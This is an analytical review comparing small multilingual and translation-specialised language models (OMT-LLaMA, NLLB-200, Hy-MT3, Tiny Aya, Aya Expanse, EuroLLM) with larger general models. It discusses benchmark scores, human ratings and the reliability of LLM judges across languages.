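In the broadest test, Meta's *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents translation models for more than 1,600 languages. Three of these, called OMT-LLaMA, began as Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The team gave them a 256,000-entry vocabulary, continued their pretraining on text in many languages, and tuned them to translate. The continued pretraining included parallel text, some of it machine-made. The team reports that all three match or exceed the baseline, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

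The main test is BOUQuET, a collection that the team created in 275 languages. The table gives chrF++ scores, with languages grouped mainly by how much parallel text exists for them:

| Direction | Language group | OMT-LLaMA 1B | OMT-LLaMA 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | High-resource | 63.0 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| Into English | Low-resource | 34.7 | 38.7 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
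| Into English | Very low-resource | 24.1 | 27.6 | 21.6 | 26.2 |
| Into English | Zero-resource | 19.9 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| From English | High-resource | 56.5 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 60.2 |
| From English | Low-resource | 25.1 | 30.8 | 13.1 | 23.7 |
| From English | Very low-resource | 14.9 | 18.8 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| From English | Zero-resource | 12.3 | 12.6 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Both | All | 33.5 | 36.7 | 25.6 | 32.9 |

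The 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.2 overall, almost as high as the 8-billion-parameter one, so the claim is well supported for both. It is weaker for the smallest model, OMT-LLaMA 1B, which leads Llama 3 70B by 0.6 points on average. That lead comes from mid- and low-resource languages, and the 1B model trails in high-resource languages and in the two groups with the least text. It also scored lower than Google's Gemma 3 27B (34.1) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B (34.5), two other general-purpose models that both larger OMT-LLaMA models beat.

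Because all the models in the table belong to the Llama 3 family, it allows an unusually direct comparison of multilingual translation training with model size. In high-resource languages, Omnilingual training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 4.1 points into English and 8.0 points from English. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters without that training raised it by 4.0 and 7.5 points. In low-resource languages, the training added 11.2 and 17.7 points, while the extra parameters added only 5.8 and 10.6. The training therefore helped about as much as a ninefold increase in size where text is plentiful, and nearly twice as much where text is scarce.

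In most comparisons between small and large models, the small one is newer, but newer techniques don't explain this result. NLLB-200, Meta's translation model from 2022, is two years older than Llama 3 70B and has less than a twentieth of the parameters (3 billion in the version tested), yet it also scored higher, at 34.6. On FLoRes+, an older and widely used test set, NLLB-200 scored 48.6, Llama 3 70B scored 43.2, and OMT-LLaMA 8B scored 49.4.

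However, overlap with a reference translation is a crude measure of quality. De Gibert and de Gibert compared automatic scores with human judgements of translations from Spanish into Esperanto. The average rank correlation was 0.12 for chrF++, which measures overlap, and 0.33 for MetricX, a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation's errors.

Alastruey and colleagues therefore also had people rate translations in 57 directions, on a scale where 5 is perfect. OMT-LLaMA had the higher average in 44 of them:

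| Direction | OMT-LLaMA | Strongest rival | Directions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between higher-resource languages | 4.03 | 3.45 | 75% of 16 |
| Higher- to lower-resource | 2.99 | 1.61 | 83% of 18 |
| Lower- to higher-resource | 3.26 | 2.69 | 80% of 15 |
| Between lower-resource languages | 2.96 | 2.66 | 62% of 8 |

OMT-LLaMA never trailed its rival by more than 0.3 points. The rival was whichever system had the best automatic scores, so it was not always Llama 3 70B, and the ratings mix several versions of OMT-LLaMA. The ratings support the general claim that specialised models translate better, but they aren't enough to establish whether the 1-billion-parameter version equals Llama 3 70B. Quality is also still modest in absolute terms. Alastruey and colleagues describe the overall rise from 2.67 to 3.38 as a step from "useless" to "useful" for many translation directions.

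### Understanding a rare language and writing it

The rival systems got their lowest human ratings, an average of 1.61, when translating into a lower-resource language, and did much better when translating out of one. Alastruey and colleagues found the same pattern on a far larger scale using the Bible, which exists in 1,560 of the languages they wanted to test.

The Omnilingual researchers used automatic scores to estimate how people would rate translations into English from each language, then counted the languages for which a system would convey the core meaning of most sentences. OMT-LLaMA 8B met this standard in 440 languages and NLLB-200 in 221. Both met a stricter standard in only about 130, so the new training mostly turned poor translations into passable ones. For translation from English, the quality of every rival system fell to nearly random after 300 to 400 languages, while that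 of the Omnilingual models did so only after about 1,200.

The asymmetry makes sense, because a model translating from Wolof into English needs to recognise just enough words to follow the sentence. It can infer others from context, names and related languages, and then it writes in English, in which it is fluent. To translate into Wolof, it has to produce every word itself, with the right spelling and endings. All the models also tended to switch to a different language, and Alastruey and colleagues had to adjust most of their scores to account for this.

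Training a small model on a language therefore helps most when the model has to write in that language. This matters for chat as well as translation, because a model that understands a question in Wolof may still be unable to answer in Wolof.

The figure of 1,200 languages counts those in which the output is better than random, which doesn't mean a speaker would find it acceptable. None of the automatic scores can show whether a sentence in a very rare language is grammatical. The Omnilingual models had trained on parallel text from the Bible, which probably helped them with the style and vocabulary of the test. The team also admits that better instructions or a few worked examples might have improved the competing models' results.

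### Specialising in a task and covering a language

OMT-LLaMA differs from Llama 3 in both its languages and its task, and other comparisons help separate the effects of the two. Google's TranslateGemma 27B is Gemma 3 27B tuned for translation. It scored 33.9 on BOUQuET, against 34.1 for the original, and trailed by a point on FLoRes+. Tuning for translation therefore brought no visible gain in chrF++ averaged over hundreds of languages, though it helped a little when translating from English into mid-resource languages (42.0 against 40.9).

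The Esperanto study includes two more translation-tuned models, TowerInstruct 7B and Tower-Plus 9B, built for 10 and 27 languages respectively, with Esperanto not among them:

| Model | Covers Esperanto by design | English to Esperanto | Esperanto to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 600M | Yes | 58.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 55.4 | 62.9 |
| Tower-Plus 9B | No | 47.0 | 64.6 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | No | 28.3 | 51.8 |

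Both Tower models did worse than Llama at translating into Esperanto, TowerInstruct by a huge margin. TowerInstruct's output often mixed languages or wasn't in Esperanto at all, and de Gibert and de Gibert suspect that tuning on a few big languages damaged its wider abilities. Tower-Plus beat Llama at translating out of Esperanto, so its translation training carried over to translating from an unfamiliar language. The Tower models started from different base models, so this isn't a clean test. The smallest NLLB model, with less than a tenth of Llama's parameters, beat all three in both directions. Human judges also preferred NLLB's translations in about half the comparisons.

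Tencent's translation models offer a better-controlled comparison because the developer, task and model size stay the same. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the company's Hunyuan team, describes an expansion from 38 languages to 102. On 64 lower-resource languages paired with Chinese or English, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 38 out of 100 to about 89. On 33 languages that the previous version already handled well, it rose by only four to six points. That smaller rise is a fair estimate of the newer recipe's effect, which leaves about 45 points that came from adding the languages.

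Alastruey and colleagues tried adapting a general model after pretraining. They chose 20 languages that OMT-LLaMA found especially hard, tuned Llama 3.1 8B on parallel text that included them, and let it look up similar translated examples when translating. Its chrF++ score for translation from English rose from 9.4 to 20.1. A version of OMT-LLaMA whose tuning had left out low-resource languages scored 24.1 without this tuning or the examples, and 29.3 with both. Broad pretraining and the larger vocabulary thus helped more than late tuning and retrieved examples did. Language coverage alone doesn't account for this advantage, because the pretraining also included parallel text, which taught the model to translate.

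With tuning alone, a small model can still beat a much larger one in languages that the larger model handles poorly. In *TopXGen*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had Gemma 3 27B write paragraphs on thousands of topics in ten low-resource languages, then had NLLB-200 translate them into English. They trained the student model on the reversed pairs, so it learned to translate the imperfect English into Gemma's original text. This works because translating into English is the easier direction, and the translation errors end up in the student's input.

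The student model was Llama 3 8B, with a separate copy tuned for each language. On MetricX, where lower is better, it scored 8.5 in Kinyarwanda and 9.3 in Xhosa, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 13.5 and 16.0 respectively. The two models scored about the same in Basque, and the larger one scored higher on overlap with the reference translations in Basque, Nepali and Swahili. The student has about a ninth of the parameters, but it did much better than the larger model where that model was weak and about as well elsewhere.

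A single student for all ten languages scored about one point lower than the separate copies on BLEU, another overlap score. Zebaze and colleagues conclude that the languages did not help one another. Covering a language matters a great deal, but in this experiment covering many at once lowered scores, which a developer would accept only for convenience. The student's training text also came from a model more than three times its size.

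Large models can also specialise in translation. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) compared 15 models on 22 language pairs. Google Translate and Tower-Plus 72B, a tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had the highest COMET scores on most pairs. Large general-purpose models trained on plenty of multilingual text scored nearly as high. NLLB performed most evenly across languages.

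Qian and Scherrer also measured what share of its vocabulary each model used to tokenize 3,000 sentences in a given language. Almost every model used very little of its vocabulary for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew, and translation involving those languages was poor. For all but one of the models they analysed, the correlation between this share and the COMET score was between 0.47 and 0.72. Having few vocabulary entries may not itself cause poor translation, since languages with few entries usually had little training text as well.

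### Tiny Aya

Tiny Aya is a general chat model that can also translate, so its results say more about language focus than about specialising in a task. Its makers did include some translation practice. They tuned it on 312,000 parallel documents in 98 languages, after removing the easiest ones and any whose reference translation looked worse than a machine's. Average chrF scores against models of similar size were:

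| Model | Flores (66 languages) | WMT24++ (55 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, 3.35B | 43.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.5 | 32.9 |

Salamanca and colleagues report that Tiny Aya beat Gemma 3 4B in 46 of the 55 languages on WMT24++. It also beat Qwen3.5 4B on average, although that model came out a few weeks later and is listed as supporting 201 languages. Tiny Aya usually loses to TranslateGemma 4B, a translation specialist of similar size, which it beat in 27 of 66 languages on Flores and 12 of 55 on WMT24++. Still, 27 wins on Flores is more than one might expect from a model also built for chat and arithmetic.

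None of these competing models is much larger than Tiny Aya, so the results don't show that focus makes up for size. The BOUQuET results come closer. In high-resource languages, Tiny Aya scored 62.7 into English and 58.5 from English, about two points below Llama 3 70B in each direction, which is a small gap for a model with a twentieth of the parameters. Over all 275 languages, however, it scored 25.8 to Llama's 32.9. Tiny Aya covers only 70 languages, so most of the 275 are outside its focus.

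### Small specialists against the strongest general models

Llama 3 70B was never the best general-purpose model for translation, and developers have tested several small specialist models against stronger ones. According to The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models*, Tencent's own report puts its Hunyuan-MT-7B, which covers 33 languages, ahead of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in most tests. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that MiLMMT-46, an open model for 46 languages, beats other specialists, including Seed-X and TranslateGemma, and is competitive with Gemini 3 Pro.

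Large models have fared better when humans judge the translations. WMT, a yearly translation competition, is the main venue for such comparisons. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems on deliberately difficult texts and had professional annotators mark the errors for about half of 30 language pairs. According to Lingohub, a translation-software company, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the leading all-round system, while Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT did well among the "constrained" systems, which had to keep to the competition's limits.

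The organisers had released an automatic ranking first. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several translations and use a quality-scoring model to pick one. Such a system partly optimises for the kind of score used to rank it. This is a good reason to trust the human results over a developer's own automatic ones.

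The choice of languages matters just as much. In the BOUQuET test, Hunyuan-MT-7B came last of 16 systems with a score of 23.8, below even the untuned Llama 3 8B. Its developers had never claimed that it supported most of the 275 languages, and Alastruey and colleagues ran it without the step that combines several candidate translations.

The newest comparison is again Tencent's own. Without extra reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 averaged 86.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model many times larger and one of the strongest open general-purpose models, averaged 86.0. Kimi scored higher in three of the four equally weighted parts of that average. Hy-MT3 drew level because it led by 82.8 to 76.9 in the fourth, translation between Mandarin and five other languages and varieties spoken in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. This is a real advantage for anyone who needs Tibetan, and it fits the pattern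 of specialization helping where general models have been trained on little text.

Kimi's average rose to 92.1 when it reasoned before translating, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Reasoning typically multiplies the computation at least several times. A larger Hy-MT3 model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, averaged 88.5 without reasoning. It beat every general-purpose model that also answered directly, with less than a thirtieth of Kimi's computation per text. For someone translating millions of product descriptions, the saved computation may matter more than a few points of quality.

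Tencent designed the method behind these scores, in which two language models list the errors in each translation. In a check on Chinese and English, the method agreed with an expert-revised ranking of paired translations 60% of the time. Individual professional annotators averaged 55%, so the method is no worse than a single professional annotator, but neither is very reliable when two translations are close in quality. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two judges, and with reasoning it also had the highest average in the comparison.

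Tencent also had people rate translations of video-game text. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 89.6, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.7 and GPT-5.5 at 88.6. It got game terms wrong in 0.08% of samples, compared with 0.54% for Gemini. The team behind the game *Honor of Kings* helped build both the training data and the evaluation, so the result reflects specialising in a subject as much as in a language.

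### Whole documents and background knowledge

Most translation tests present one sentence or short passage at a time, which suits small specialists. Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenWHO*, used health courses from the World Health Organization instead. These had sat behind a login page, so the models had probably not seen them in training. The team translated one course on hand hygiene from English into nine lower-resource languages, and compared the largest NLLB model, with 54 billion parameters, with three general-purpose ones:

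| Model | Average chrF++ |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole documents | 55.3 |
| NLLB 54B, single sentences | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.0 |

Gemini's lead over NLLB depended on seeing the whole document. When both translated sentence by sentence, their scores were within 1.5 points of each other. Context can show which of several technical terms a course has been using, or what "it" refers to, and NLLB was trained only on isolated sentences. On the health texts, however, the extra context did not improve MetricX scores. On literary texts it improved both MetricX and chrF++, and all three general models beat NLLB on chrF++.

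In the same results, Merx and colleagues found that specialist models could roughly match much larger general ones. An NLLB model with a twelfth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3, and one with an eighth of Gemma 3 27B's parameters performed about as well as Gemma. They point out that developers could train specialists on whole documents, which would make the comparison fairer. Size may still matter for using context, since Gemini and DeepSeek improved when given whole health documents and Gemma did not.

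The source text doesn't always supply everything a translator needs. An earlier Tencent model translated the name of a person, Xia Yuyu, as "the summer rains", which is what the characters mean when they aren't read as a name. On a test of long, knowledge-heavy Chinese and English texts, the 7-billion-parameter Hy-MT3 scored 83.9, the larger Hy-MT3 scored 88.9, and Kimi, without extra reasoning, scored 92.0. *Hy-MT3* attributes the remaining gap to large models' greater capacity to store knowledge of the world.

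## Open-ended answers and how they are judged

A translation test comes with reference answers, but a request for a cover letter or travel advice has no single correct answer, so someone has to decide which response is better. Hiring people to do this in dozens of languages is slow and expensive, so most developers use a judge model, a strong language model that is given the request and the responses and picks the better one. The best-known case of a multilingual-focused model beating a much larger one depends on a judge model's choices.

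### Aya Expanse 32B and Llama 3.1 70B

In December 2024, Dang and colleagues reported that Aya Expanse 32B had won 54.0% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Their test, m-ArenaHard, starts from 500 difficult English prompts collected by LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The team used Google Translate to produce versions in the other 22 languages that Aya Expanse covers. Both models answered the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between the answers. Aya Expanse also came out ahead of three other models:

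| Rival | Parameters | Languages officially supported | Aya Expanse 32B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141B (39B active) | 5 | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 8 | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32B | 29 | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27B | No multilingual claim | 51.8% |

Llama officially supports eight languages, seven of which are among the 23 in the test. In the other 16, Aya Expanse was compared with a model whose makers did not claim to support the language. Aya Expanse's wider coverage is a real advantage for speakers of Polish or Korean, but it means the result depends on language coverage as well as on how much a model can do with its parameters.

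The Gemma result also makes the win over Llama less impressive. Gemma 2 27B is smaller than Aya Expanse 32B, yet it came closer to a tie than Llama did. Llama seems to have been the weaker family in these languages at smaller sizes too, since Aya Expanse 8B won 70.6% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B and 60.4% with Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B was therefore easier to beat than its size suggests. The 2.2-fold size gap was also modest. At the rate of progress that Xiao and colleagues measured, newer models make up a gap of that size in under four months, and Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024.

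Dang and colleagues also tested Aya Expanse on easier prompts from a collection called Dolly, where it did much better, winning 89.9% of comparisons with Mixtral. They attribute this partly to having used other prompts from the same collection in training, so m-ArenaHard is the fairer test.

### What a near-even win rate can hide

When two models each win about half of their head-to-head comparisons, both could be bad, or one could be more accurate and the other more pleasant to read. In the same report, Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Aya Expanse 32B on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

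An average over 23 languages can also hide large differences between them. As a hypothetical example, if Aya Expanse won 60% of comparisons in the 16 languages that Llama doesn't officially support and 40% in the other seven, its average would be 53.9%, almost exactly the published figure. Dang and colleagues gave only the average for the comparison with Llama. They did give results by language for the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse against Gemma 2 9B, and Aya Expanse won in all eight languages they reported, including English.

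The margin of error is also hard to estimate. Testing 500 prompts in 23 languages gave about 11,500 comparisons. If they were all independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. But the prompts are translations of the same 500 requests, and a model that gives the better answer in French will often do so in Polish too. If the winner for each prompt were the same in every language, there would really be only 500 comparisons, and the margin would be about 4.4 points, slightly more than Aya Expanse's lead. The true margin is somewhere between these two figures.

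### Judge models outside English

Dang and colleagues also tried a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini. Compared with GPT-4o, it raised Aya Expanse 8B's win rate against Gemma 2 9B by 9.3 points, more than twice the larger Aya Expanse model's four-point lead over Llama. They considered the smaller judge biased towards Aya Expanse and reported the GPT-4o results instead. Cohere Labs' information page for the model, *aya-expanse-32b*, calls this the conservative choice. GPT-4o was the more conservative of the two judges, but that doesn't show it was neutral.

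Dang and colleagues justify using a judge model by citing Üstün and colleagues, who found a high correlation between judge models and human raters for the earlier Aya 101. Dang and colleagues did not have people compare Aya Expanse's answers with Llama's.

Most of the evidence for judge models comes from English, where an influential early study found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. It also found that judge models were swayed by the order of the answers, preferred longer ones and favoured answers they had written themselves. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that recounts this work, found 650 studies using judge models in the main archive of language-technology research. Only 33 of them evaluated answers in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those 33 relied on a single judge. According to the survey, judge models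 often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five judge models gave consistent verdicts across 25 languages. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3. A judge choosing between two equally common verdicts would, at that level, give the same verdict in two languages only 65% of the time. Judges were least consistent in low-resource languages. Larger judges and those with more multilingual training were not reliably more consistent, but combining several judges improved consistency.

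Random errors and systematic bias have different effects on a win rate. If a model truly deserves to win a share $w$ of comparisons and the judge picks the wrong answer at random with probability $e$, the observed win rate is

$$w_{\text{obs}} = w(1-e) + (1-w)e$$

With $w = 60\%$ and $e = 30\%$, the observed rate is 54%. As long as the judge is right more than half the time, random errors pull the win rate towards 50% but can't move it past 50%. Only a bias towards one model's answers could create a false lead. If random errors were the only problem, Aya Expanse's true lead over Llama would be larger than four points.

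Such a bias is plausible because Aya Expanse's preference training rewarded answers that a scoring model rated highly, which may have moved its style towards what judge models generally score well. Human raters also have style preferences, and those in Üstün and colleagues' study favoured Aya 101's much longer answers. A human comparison would still show whether speakers of these languages prefer the same answers that GPT-4o chose.

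### Translated prompts

Machine translation is another possible source of error, since a badly translated prompt may test whether a model can guess what the English meant. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) compared human translations of four tests with machine translations by NLLB. Models' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points on average, and each model's stronger and weaker languages stayed largely the same.

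However, machine translation did not affect all models equally. On the story-ending test, averaged over ten languages, it made almost no difference to XLM-R's score, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ by about one point and that of Aya 101 by nearly five. Aya 101's lead over BLOOMZ therefore shrank from 13.2 points to 9.6, so translated prompts don't automatically favour models like Aya.

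Rajaee and colleagues tested older models on questions with fixed answers, but a mistranslation may matter more when a model has to write a whole reply. Both versions of their tests were translated from English, so the study can't show how models handle requests that Swahili or Thai speakers would write themselves.

Salamanca and colleagues took more care over translation when they evaluated Tiny Aya in 66 languages. They used translated versions of two prompt sets. mDolly, based on Dolly, contains everyday requests, such as describing a morning from a two-year-old's point of view. mArenaHard, based on a newer version of Arena-Hard, contains difficult ones, many about code or mathematics. For mDolly, they removed prompts that annotators had marked as nonsensical after translation. Coding questions translated especially badly, so they had a model separate the ordinary text from the code, translated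 only the text and put the code back.

The test prompts could still give Tiny Aya an advantage, because the systems that translated them also produced much of its tuning data. Tiny Aya may therefore be unusually familiar with these systems' phrasing. The Dolly test set also deliberately leaves out questions about particular cultures or places, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can help with local matters.

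### From win rates to a rubric

During Tiny Aya's development, Salamanca and colleagues found a case where the win rate was nearly useless. An early version won more than 90% of Welsh comparisons with Gemma 3 4B because it could write in Welsh, regardless of quality. Gemma's answers may have been more accurate, but the verdicts depended mostly on the language of the answers.

Results like this can also inflate an average. If a model won 90% of comparisons in ten of 66 languages and 50% in the rest, its average win rate would be 56%. That would look like a modest lead in every language, even though the model had no lead in most of them.

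The team had two other complaints about win rates. Small changes in style can flip a verdict, which makes results unstable on small test sets, and it is hard to tell which qualities decided the verdict. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate each answer separately from 1 to 7 on four criteria: following instructions, naturalness, coherence and accuracy. A 7 for naturalness means that a native speaker might have written the text, and a 1 means that it is incomprehensible or in the wrong language. The judge had to give a short reason for each rating. If $\bar r$ is the average of the four ratings, the score out of 100 is

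$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\bar r - 1}{6}$$

The rubric still gives a lot of weight to the language of the answer. An accurate, coherent English answer to a Welsh question scores at most 50, because the instructions call for a 1 on both naturalness and following instructions. A fluent, well-organised Welsh answer that is completely false could get 1 on accuracy and 7 on the other three criteria, for a score of 75. This weighting may suit a reader who knows no English, but it makes a high score weak evidence of accuracy.

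Salamanca and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because it was the best and most critical judge in their early tests. They say this agrees with *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated models in 30 languages on tasks that included open-ended writing and judging other models' answers. GPT-4.1 was not one of the teacher models that wrote Tiny Aya's training answers, so a bias toward its own style should not directly help Tiny Aya.

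According to the 2026 survey of judge models, these models agree with people fairly well when comparing two answers but less well when scoring single answers, especially in Bengali and Odia. Scoring single answers with the rubric therefore makes the results easier to interpret, but possibly less reliable in some of the languages that matter most here.

### Tiny Aya's results

The table shows the average score on each test, the standard deviation across languages, and how often the models avoided answering in a language other than the user's (language confusion). The team measured language confusion by checking each line of an answer with FastText, a program that identifies languages. FastText does not support all 66 languages, so the language confusion averages cover fewer.

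| Model | mDolly score | Variation | Right language | mArenaHard score | Variation | Right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, 3.35B | 86.9 | 6.2 | 97.4% | 67.4 | 6.1 | 91.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 | 24.9 | 94.1% | 65.8 | 23.2 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.1 | 18.3 | 96.4% | 76.7 | 15.5 | 94.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.3 | 30.2 | 94.3% | 70.1 | 28.5 | 92.3% |

Tiny Aya did best on everyday prompts, but on difficult ones it trailed Qwen3.5 by more than nine points. Qwen3.5 also stayed in the right language more often on the difficult prompts, and it might have scored even higher if Salamanca and colleagues had not switched off its extra reasoning. As in the translation tests, none of the other models is much larger than Tiny Aya.

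Tiny Aya's most distinctive result is how little its scores vary between languages. On mDolly, Gemma 3 4B scored higher than Tiny Aya in 35 of the 66 languages, including English (97.5 against 92.0), Hindi, Tamil and Russian. Tiny Aya had the higher average because it won by wide margins in other languages, such as Welsh (85.4 against 27.0) and Zulu (75.3 against 21.4). The comparison with Qwen3.5 is closer to what the averages suggest, with Tiny Aya ahead in 36 languages and behind in 29. On mArenaHard, Tiny Aya was ahead of Qwen3.5 in only ten languages.

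Tiny Aya keeps most of this quality when compressed to run on a phone. The team's preferred compressed version takes up 2.14 gigabytes and scored 1.4 points lower on mDolly on average. The loss tended to be larger in languages with less text online.

Language confusion explains only a small part of the differences. On mDolly, Tiny Aya answered in the right language just 3.3 percentage points more often than Gemma, but its score was 9.3 points higher. For Welsh, FastText identified 94% of Gemma's mDolly answers as being in the right language, yet the judge gave them only 26.8 out of 100 for naturalness. Gemma's problem in the finished test was mostly bad Welsh, which a language check alone would have missed.

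### Fluency and substance

Salamanca and colleagues published naturalness scores separately, which makes it possible to work out the average of the other three criteria:

| Model | mDolly: naturalness | mDolly: other criteria | mArenaHard: naturalness | mArenaHard: other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | 92.6 | 85.0 | 81.1 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.4 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 75.3 |

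Tiny Aya's lead is mainly in naturalness. On everyday prompts, it beat Gemma by 13.4 points on naturalness and 7.9 points on the other criteria. On difficult prompts, its lead over Gemma was entirely in naturalness. Qwen3.5 wrote about as naturally as Tiny Aya on those prompts and was 12.5 points ahead on the other criteria.

The other criteria partly measure language as well as substance, because an answer in the wrong language also loses points for not following instructions. English avoids this problem, since all three models write it well. On the difficult English prompts, Tiny Aya scored 64.9 on these criteria, Gemma 79.7 and Qwen3.5 88.9. Such large gaps between models of similar size suggest that Tiny Aya is weaker at the coding and mathematics that make up much of the test.

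The order changes in Swahili, where Tiny Aya scored 63.3 on the same criteria, almost as high as in English, while Gemma fell to 44.7 and Qwen3.5 to 57.2. Tiny Aya therefore leads in substance in some languages, because its rivals perform much worse in Swahili than in English. The absolute scores may be too high for all three models if the judge is too generous in low-resource languages, and Salamanca and colleagues did not have Swahili speakers check them.

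A large general-purpose model would probably be harder for Tiny Aya to beat, even in Swahili. Once such a model writes the language acceptably, Tiny Aya loses most of its advantage, and the larger model is better at coding, mathematics and factual questions.

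## Knowledge, mathematics and reasoning

Tiny Aya writes better everyday answers than other models of its size, but it usually scores lower when each question has one right answer. Salamanca and colleagues used four tests of this kind. Global MMLU is a translated version of the MMLU exam, and INCLUDE collects exam questions originally written in 44 languages. Global PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, such as cleaning electronics with window cleaner or with rubbing alcohol. GlobalMGSM consists of school arithmetic problems, and the model has to produce the number itself. The average scores were:

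| Model | Global MMLU (42 languages) | INCLUDE (44) | Global PIQA (116) | GlobalMGSM (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, 3.35B | 44.9% | 45.1% | 68.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.3% | 48.9% | 70.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.3% | 52.2% | 74.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 54.8% | 56.9% | 79.3% | 62.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 46.8% | 52.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 37.2% | 39.4% | 63.2% | 22.6% |

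Guessing scores 25% on Global MMLU, so Tiny Aya is about 20 points above chance and Qwen3.5 about 30. Some of the other models had a thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Tiny Aya had no such mode, so the team switched it off in the others, as in the open-ended tests.

In arithmetic, Tiny Aya's scores vary much less between languages than the other models' do, and it scored highest of these models in African languages. But its scores are more even partly because its best scores are lower. One standard deviation above the average is 64.5% for Tiny Aya and 94.5% for Qwen3. On the three multiple-choice tests, Tiny Aya's scores vary slightly more between languages than Gemma 3's.

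Tiny Aya's smaller size explains little of the shortfall. It has about a sixth fewer parameters than the 4-billion-parameter models. By Dhaliwal and colleagues' estimate of how accuracy rises with size, that difference would account for about 2.3 points, but Qwen3 leads by 8.1 points in arithmetic.

Training volume probably explains more. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens and Cohere trained Tiny Aya on 6 trillion, so by the $6ND$ rule Qwen3 4B took about seven times as much compute. But Gemma 3 4B scored slightly higher than Tiny Aya on all four tests, even though Google trained it on only 4 trillion tokens. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, mostly in six European languages, and came last on all four. The content of the training data must therefore matter as well as the amount.

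Ministral 3 beat Tiny Aya on all three multiple-choice tests, even though it supports only about a dozen languages, none of them from Africa or South Asia. Language coverage may matter less on these tests because a model can choose an answer without writing a sentence. It needs only a rough interpretation of the question and the relevant fact, which it may have learned from text in another language.

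Salamanca and colleagues tested local knowledge with NormAd, a set of questions about manners in 75 countries, which they asked in local languages. In 39 countries, at least one of the four Tiny Aya versions beat Gemma 3 4B. That is a weak result, because four versions had a chance to beat one rival. If all five models were equally good and their errors independent, a Tiny Aya version would come first in about 60 countries. The versions are closely related, so the expected number is lower than 60, but 39 is still little evidence that Tiny Aya's multilingual focus gave it better local knowledge.

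On BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, the models generally did better when the questions were in English. The difference was largest for Africa and South Asia. The models had apparently learned some facts about these places that they could not retrieve in the local language.

### EuroLLM against larger models

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) tests more directly whether a multilingual focus can replace size. It presents a model with 22.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, that covers the 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. The paper compares this model with Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model three times its size, and with Apertus 70B, a Swiss model that also has a multilingual focus. No model used a thinking mode.

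The table gives average scores in the official EU languages. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage, MMLU-ProX is a harder variant of MMLU, and ARC contains school science questions. MGSM is the original version of the arithmetic test and covers few EU languages besides German, Spanish and French.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | MMLU-ProX | ARC | MGSM |
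|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 9B | 49.9 | 61.5 | 39.0 | 80.7 | 71.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 62.6 | 65.6 | 46.8 | 84.1 | 77.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 68.6 | 61.7 | 37.8 | 79.6 | 73.6 |
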